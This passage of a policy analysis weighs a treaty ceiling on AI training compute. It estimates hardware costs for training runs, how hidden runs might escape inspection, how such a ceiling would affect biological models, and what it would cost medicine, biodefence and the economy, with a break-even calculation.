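The hardware needed for a training run depends on how fast each chip works in practice. An Nvidia H100 has a top speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Epoch AI's central estimate is that it achieves about half of that, or roughly 5 × 10^14.

The next table uses that speed to calculate how many chips a 100-day run would need, a length Epoch AI takes as typical for the largest models. It assumes rent of $2 per chip per hour and power of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The purchase prices use Epoch AI's range of $24,000 to $48,000 per H100, including the chip's share of the servers and network.

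| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Rent | Cost of buying the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 234 | $1.1 million | $6–11 million | 0.35 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,340 | $11 million | $56–112 million | 3.5 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 23,400 | $112 million | $0.6–1.1 billion | 35 megawatts |

The cost of renting hardware for 10^24 FLOP agrees with MIRI's estimate of around a million dollars. These costs are for one successful run and exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

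MIRI also calculated that 16 H100s, the largest group of chips its draft agreement leaves unmonitored, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. This assumes each chip averages 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. That is the H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which nobody sustains in practice, or half its top speed in the less precise 8-bit format, so MIRI's figure is right for efficient 8-bit training. At Epoch AI's central speed, the same 16 chips would need about 1,460 days, and a thousand H100s would need 23 days instead of 12.

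Inspectors would still be wise to use MIRI's figure, since someone breaking a treaty might be good at training models. MIRI thinks a 730-day run would be unprecedented and might be detected, but it doubts that anyone can reliably monitor groups of chips as small as 16.

### Finding a hidden run

A training run at any of these levels would use a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about one in 850 of them, a run of 10^25 about one in 8,500, and a run of 10^24 about one in 85,000.

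If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of those chips, the missing 0.1% would equal 20,000 H100s. A group that held them all and connected them well could reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days and 10^26 in about four months. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, and most would be broken, idle or doing something harmless. But even a search this thorough could miss enough chips for a forbidden run, and each tenfold cut in the ceiling makes the search ten times harder.

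The owner of a declared data centre might not need to hide any chips to carry out a forbidden training run. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. A tenth of it could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three days. A company could therefore fit a forbidden run between jobs for paying customers, and only records of what the chips had done would reveal it.

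They also could not limit themselves to the famous AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, smaller developers and systems that recommend videos or advertisements.

### Biological models far below the line

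A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have covered no known specialised biological models, which are built to work with proteins and genetic sequences. Epoch AI searched for biological models above that level and found none, though a few have passed 10^23. Epoch AI's 2024 count, *Large-Scale AI Models*, found 221 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which 198 were language models. The other 23 included biological sequence, image, video and robotics models.

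Useful protein models can be much smaller still. The largest protein model in the filtering experiment by Maiwald and colleagues took roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP. At the speed and rental price used above, 16 H100s could train it in nine days for about $7,000.

This is why President Biden's order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the 10^26 it used for general models. Like the EU's threshold, it did not prohibit any training.

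A treaty could copy this design and add a separate biological ceiling. Lowering the general ceiling to 10^23 FLOP would be a blunter alternative, since at least 324 models had passed that level by May 2025. The EU uses 10^23 FLOP only as the threshold at which a model that generates language counts as general-purpose. A 100-day run of that size needs only 23 H100s and about $110,000 in rent, so the lower ceiling would apply to universities and small companies.

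To enforce a separate biological ceiling, inspectors would have to look at a developer's data to tell whether it is mainly biological, whereas they can count operations without seeing the data. A developer could also train on 40% biological sequences and 60% ordinary text and be subject only to the general limit. Even a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP is about 17 times the compute used to train that protein model. For these tools, the data controls that Pannu wants would probably help more than a lower compute ceiling.

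## What a ceiling would cost in medicine, biodefence and the wider economy

Most of the scientific gains researchers have measured came from existing models, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using. The main loss from a ceiling would be the better models that larger training runs would have produced. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that loss, but simple arithmetic shows how large it could be before a ceiling did more harm than good.

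### What people would keep and what they would lose

The treaty by Miotti and Wasil would cause much larger losses than that draft, because it would also ban the use of the largest existing models. Existing models that stayed legal would still slowly lose value, because they lack information published after their training. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would rule out large updates, although search tools could supply newer papers.

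The figures from Ho and colleagues imply that new models would continue to improve at a little over half the usual pace if training compute stopped growing. A ban on research into better training methods would help keep a ceiling effective, but it would also take away much of the remaining progress.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) gives some idea of how much scientific progress depends on future models. The study examined about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and used an economic model to explore how much faster science could go. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's present abilities, and could grow 15- or 16-fold if AI did every non-physical step. A ceiling would mostly put the growth beyond that doubling at risk, because the doubling needs only existing models.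 But Anthropic sells these models, the study presents its figures as scenarios, not forecasts, and the figures are for fields with little laboratory work.

### Gains in medicine and biology

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports one of the clearest laboratory results. GPT-5 tried to improve a routine method of copying genes, using harmless materials. It proposed eight to ten changes at a time, scientists tested them and uploaded the results, and the model used these to plan the next round. From the same amount of DNA, the best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method.

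Repeat experiments confirmed the gain, but one simple change in handling accounted for most of it. Many other changes that looked good at first did less well when the scientists retested them, and OpenAI says the improvements are specific to its set-up. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so a ceiling adopted now would not take this gain away.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step towards some kinds of drug. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs and found working ones for 14 of 15 targets. The success rate was 26.7% for Claude Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% for those of the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, compared with a typical 10 to 15% in the field.

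Most of the improvement over normal practice therefore came with the weaker model. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, with nearly three times the computing budget per target, its success rate rose to 35.1%. Giving the model more time and computing power per target, which a limit on training would still allow, seems to have helped more than using a better model, though the sets of targets differed slightly.

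Claude also relied on other people's protein-design models, all of which were open-source (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*). It chose among these models, ran them and ranked the results, following a prompt of about 16,000 words that set out what an expert would know. Specialised models like these need far less training compute than any general ceiling would allow, so developers could keep improving them.

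Stronger general models may still matter a lot. HLTH reports that researchers using Claude Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug discovery about tenfold. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's scientists preferred the model's molecular biology ideas to those of weaker models in about 80% of blind comparisons. Mythos 5 also built a small specialised model that reportedly outperformed a published one 100 times its size. These results come from Anthropic, which sells the model. But if general models become good at building specialised ones, a ceiling on general models would slow progress on specialised models too.

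Surveys suggest that scientists need both general and specialised models. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists and found that they use general models mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones for predictions in their own field. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 46% of the scientists who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its work. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. A laboratory in that position gains little from a model that only produces more ideas, but it would gain from one that was better at picking which idea to test. Hall notes that the scientists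 came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

Larger claims about AI's effect on research need more caution. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the survey measures what 250 people expect, not what has happened. In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned a 2024 study of AI's effect on research because it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

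### From a promising molecule to a medicine

As of October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic*. The closest candidate, zasocitinib, was due for a decision in early 2027, and people dispute how much of it was AI's work.

Another candidate, rentosertib, began a phase 3 trial for a fatal lung disease in 2026 (Pacheco, 2026, *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*). It had entered human trials before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so its discovery didn't depend on anything like today's frontier models.

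Clinical trials limit how much time faster drug design can save. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two of them for design. Making design ten times faster would save 1.8 years, or 18% of the total. Anthropic itself says many delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability.

AI could help more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. According to FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those pass phase 3, so about 6 or 7% pass all three. Raising the phase 2 rate to 50% would increase the number of successful drugs by half. Nobody has shown that a frontier model can do this, but if a future one could, a ceiling that prevented its development would do far more harm than the results so far suggest.

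### Defence against epidemics

A ceiling that keeps a better model from attackers also keeps it from vaccine researchers. How much this would weaken a country's biological defences depends on what those defences consist of.

A ceiling would do little harm to early detection, which mainly needs money, machines and places to take samples. Detection works by collecting samples, from sewage for example, and sequencing all the genetic material in them to look for anything unfamiliar. *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022), from the Washington think tank IFP, calls for large public investments in this sequencing and in medical countermeasures. A general ceiling would also do little direct harm to the screening of DNA orders, because it runs on specialised software.

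A ceiling could do more harm to the design of treatments and vaccines. One of the targets in Anthropic's protein experiment came from a deadly virus, and Claude found proteins that attach to it. Those proteins are a long way from a treatment, but in a new epidemic a better model might save weeks in the early work on one. Doctors would still have to test the treatment, and factories would have to make it.

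A ceiling could also narrow defenders' lead over attackers. Without one, vetted researchers can use the strongest closed models, while most attackers have only public ones, which are about four to eight months behind. If a ceiling were set at today's frontier, open-weight developers could catch up, and the lead would largely disappear. MIRI's lower ceiling would preserve the lead for longer, because nobody could legally train a public model as large as the existing closed ones.

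Supporters of a ceiling can answer that a lead of a few months does little to help build defences that take years, such as vaccine factories. Slower progress would help more, provided that governments used the time to build them.

### The wider economy

Codreanu and colleagues make the most ambitious economic case for AI. Output per person in America has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and new ideas are one of the main causes. If AI proves to be a better way of finding ideas, it could raise the growth rate rather than give output a single boost. A ceiling that prevented this would cost more every year. Fifteen of the paper's 18 authors have posts at Google or Google DeepMind, which would profit if governments believed the argument. However, the paper itself says that bottlenecks will govern AI's impact.

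Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic output differ widely. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs, which earns fees from the industry's investors, estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise US output by about 1% over ten years. Both forecasts predate the models discussed here and may be too low.

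If these gains build up evenly over ten years in a $30 trillion American economy, and a ceiling prevents half of them, a forecast gain of 1% would mean a loss of $15 billion in the first year and $150 billion in the tenth. With a forecast gain of 7%, the loss would be $105 billion in the first year and about $1 trillion in the tenth.

Developers' revenue is a poor substitute for these figures. It can overstate the loss, because a ceiling would not stop a company like OpenAI, which was taking in more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, from selling existing models. It can also understate the loss, because it leaves out the benefit customers get beyond what they pay. Revenue is a better guide to how hard the companies would fight a ceiling.

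### The break-even condition

A ceiling pays for itself when

yearly fall in the probability of catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe > yearly benefit forgone

Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States more than $16 trillion, or about 90% of a year's output. About $7.6 trillion of that was lost output, and the rest was the value they put on deaths, lasting illness and poorer mental health. If a ceiling costs $100 billion a year, it has to reduce the yearly probability of such a disaster by more than 0.625 percentage points ($100 billion ÷ $16 trillion) to be worth its cost.

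The table shows the reduction needed, in percentage points a year, for other values.

| Yearly benefit forgone | Catastrophe costs $5 trillion | $16 trillion | $160 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.00625 |
| $100 billion | 2 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| $1 trillion | 20 | 6.25 | 0.625 |

The $5 trillion column uses IFP's lower bound for the American cost of a future natural pandemic. When IFP updated its COVID-19 estimate in 2022, it again got about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion, but found less economic damage and more harm to mental health than in the original estimate. Across that range, the reduction needed at a cost of $100 billion is about 0.45 to 1 percentage point.

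A reduction of 0.625 percentage points is large. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack on the scale of COVID-19 were 1%, a ceiling would have to prevent nearly two-thirds of such attacks to be worth $100 billion a year. If the chance were 0.5%, even a ceiling that prevented every attack would not be worth that much. The reduction must also be in addition to what safeguards and DNA screening would achieve.

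The result is different for more damaging attacks. Anthropic's estimates for a novel weapon at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19, combined with the earlier assumption of 20 capable groups, give a yearly chance of between about 0.001% and 0.4%. If such an attack caused $160 trillion in losses, a ceiling costing $100 billion a year would have to reduce that chance by 0.0625 percentage points to break even. At the top of the range, it would be worthwhile if it prevented one such attack in six, but at the bottom, even preventing every attack would not justify the cost. The case for such a ceiling therefore depends mainly on rare, extreme attacks, whose probability is the hardest to estimate.

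It is nearly impossible for a ceiling to cover its cost by preventing chemical attacks alone. Even if a chemical attack caused $100 billion of damage, a ceiling that cost $100 billion a year would have to prevent one such attack every year to break even.

Other ways of spending $100 billion may also do more good. In 2020 Cutler and Summers estimated that spending about that much to test 30 million Americans a week for a year, and trace their contacts, would save 233,000 lives and nearly $3 trillion, CBS News reported. The estimated return was so high partly because an epidemic had already begun. But a government would pay for mass testing only during an epidemic, whereas it would pay for a ceiling every year.

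### Deaths, delay and who pays

Some people object to putting a price on deaths, and IFP's totals depend on its valuing a year of healthy life at about $500,000. Counting lives directly avoids both problems, but it doesn't necessarily favour a ceiling. IFP expected COVID-19 to cause between 1.1 million and 1.4 million excess deaths in the United States. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar disaster by 0.625 percentage points would save about 7,000 to 9,000 American lives a year on average. A ceiling that achieved this would still cause more deaths than it prevented if each year it also delayed by 12 months a new drug that would have saved 10,000 lives a year.

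A better argument for a ceiling is that states can lift it later, whereas nobody can take back a model that has spread or bring an epidemic's victims back to life. Most of the benefits a ceiling held back would arrive late instead of never. At the 3% yearly discount that IFP applies to future health, a two-year delay reduces a benefit's value by about 6%. It can therefore make sense to accept a temporary ceiling that narrowly fails the break-even test, if states use the time to find out how dangerous the models are. One such study, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, cost only $1.9 million, which is tiny next to $100 billion.

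But patients who die during the delay would never benefit from the treatments. States might also fail to lift the ceiling, because an official who keeps it too long is unlikely to be blamed for medicines that nobody invented.

The harms and benefits of a ceiling would also fall on different people. The United States would bear much of the commercial loss because most of the largest models are American. People with diseases that have no good treatment could lose most, wherever they live. Protection from epidemics would reach everyone, including citizens of countries that refused to sign, so each government would have a reason to let others bear the losses. The figure of $16 trillion covers only American losses, so it suits a calculation for the United States alone. An assessment of a worldwide treaty should count harms and benefits everywhere, which could change the result.

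### Exempting medical research

Scher and colleagues would allow an exemption for large medical training runs, which makes sense in a treaty against superintelligence because a narrow medical model is unlikely to take over the world. In a treaty against biological weapons, the same exemption could let through the most worrying models, because a model that is very good at designing vaccines needs information about how viruses infect people and escape the immune system.

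A developer could abuse the exemption by calling a general model medical. Inspectors would struggle to object, because medical researchers use general models for much of their reading, coding and statistics. The developer could also distill the finished model into an ordinary product. Governments might abuse the exemption more than developers would. The Soviet Union ran much of its secret biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially worked on medicines and vaccines.

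The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can allow medical uses of dangerous materials. Each member may hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and inspectors check the sites that make them. A similar limit would be harder to apply to AI models because, unlike a stock of chemicals, they can't be weighed and can be copied without being used up.

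An exempt model would therefore have to stay in an inspected data centre, with vetted users and records of what they asked. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists already works similarly without a treaty. A treaty version would be harder to run. Drug companies might refuse to let an international body see their questions, which can reveal what they are working on. A single facility holding the world's best biological model would also attract thieves.

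States could reduce these risks by approving only models whose developers had removed dangerous virology from the training data, and by testing each model before anyone used it. Cancer and heart disease researchers would lose little under this rule, but researchers preparing for epidemics would lose the most because they need the removed knowledge.
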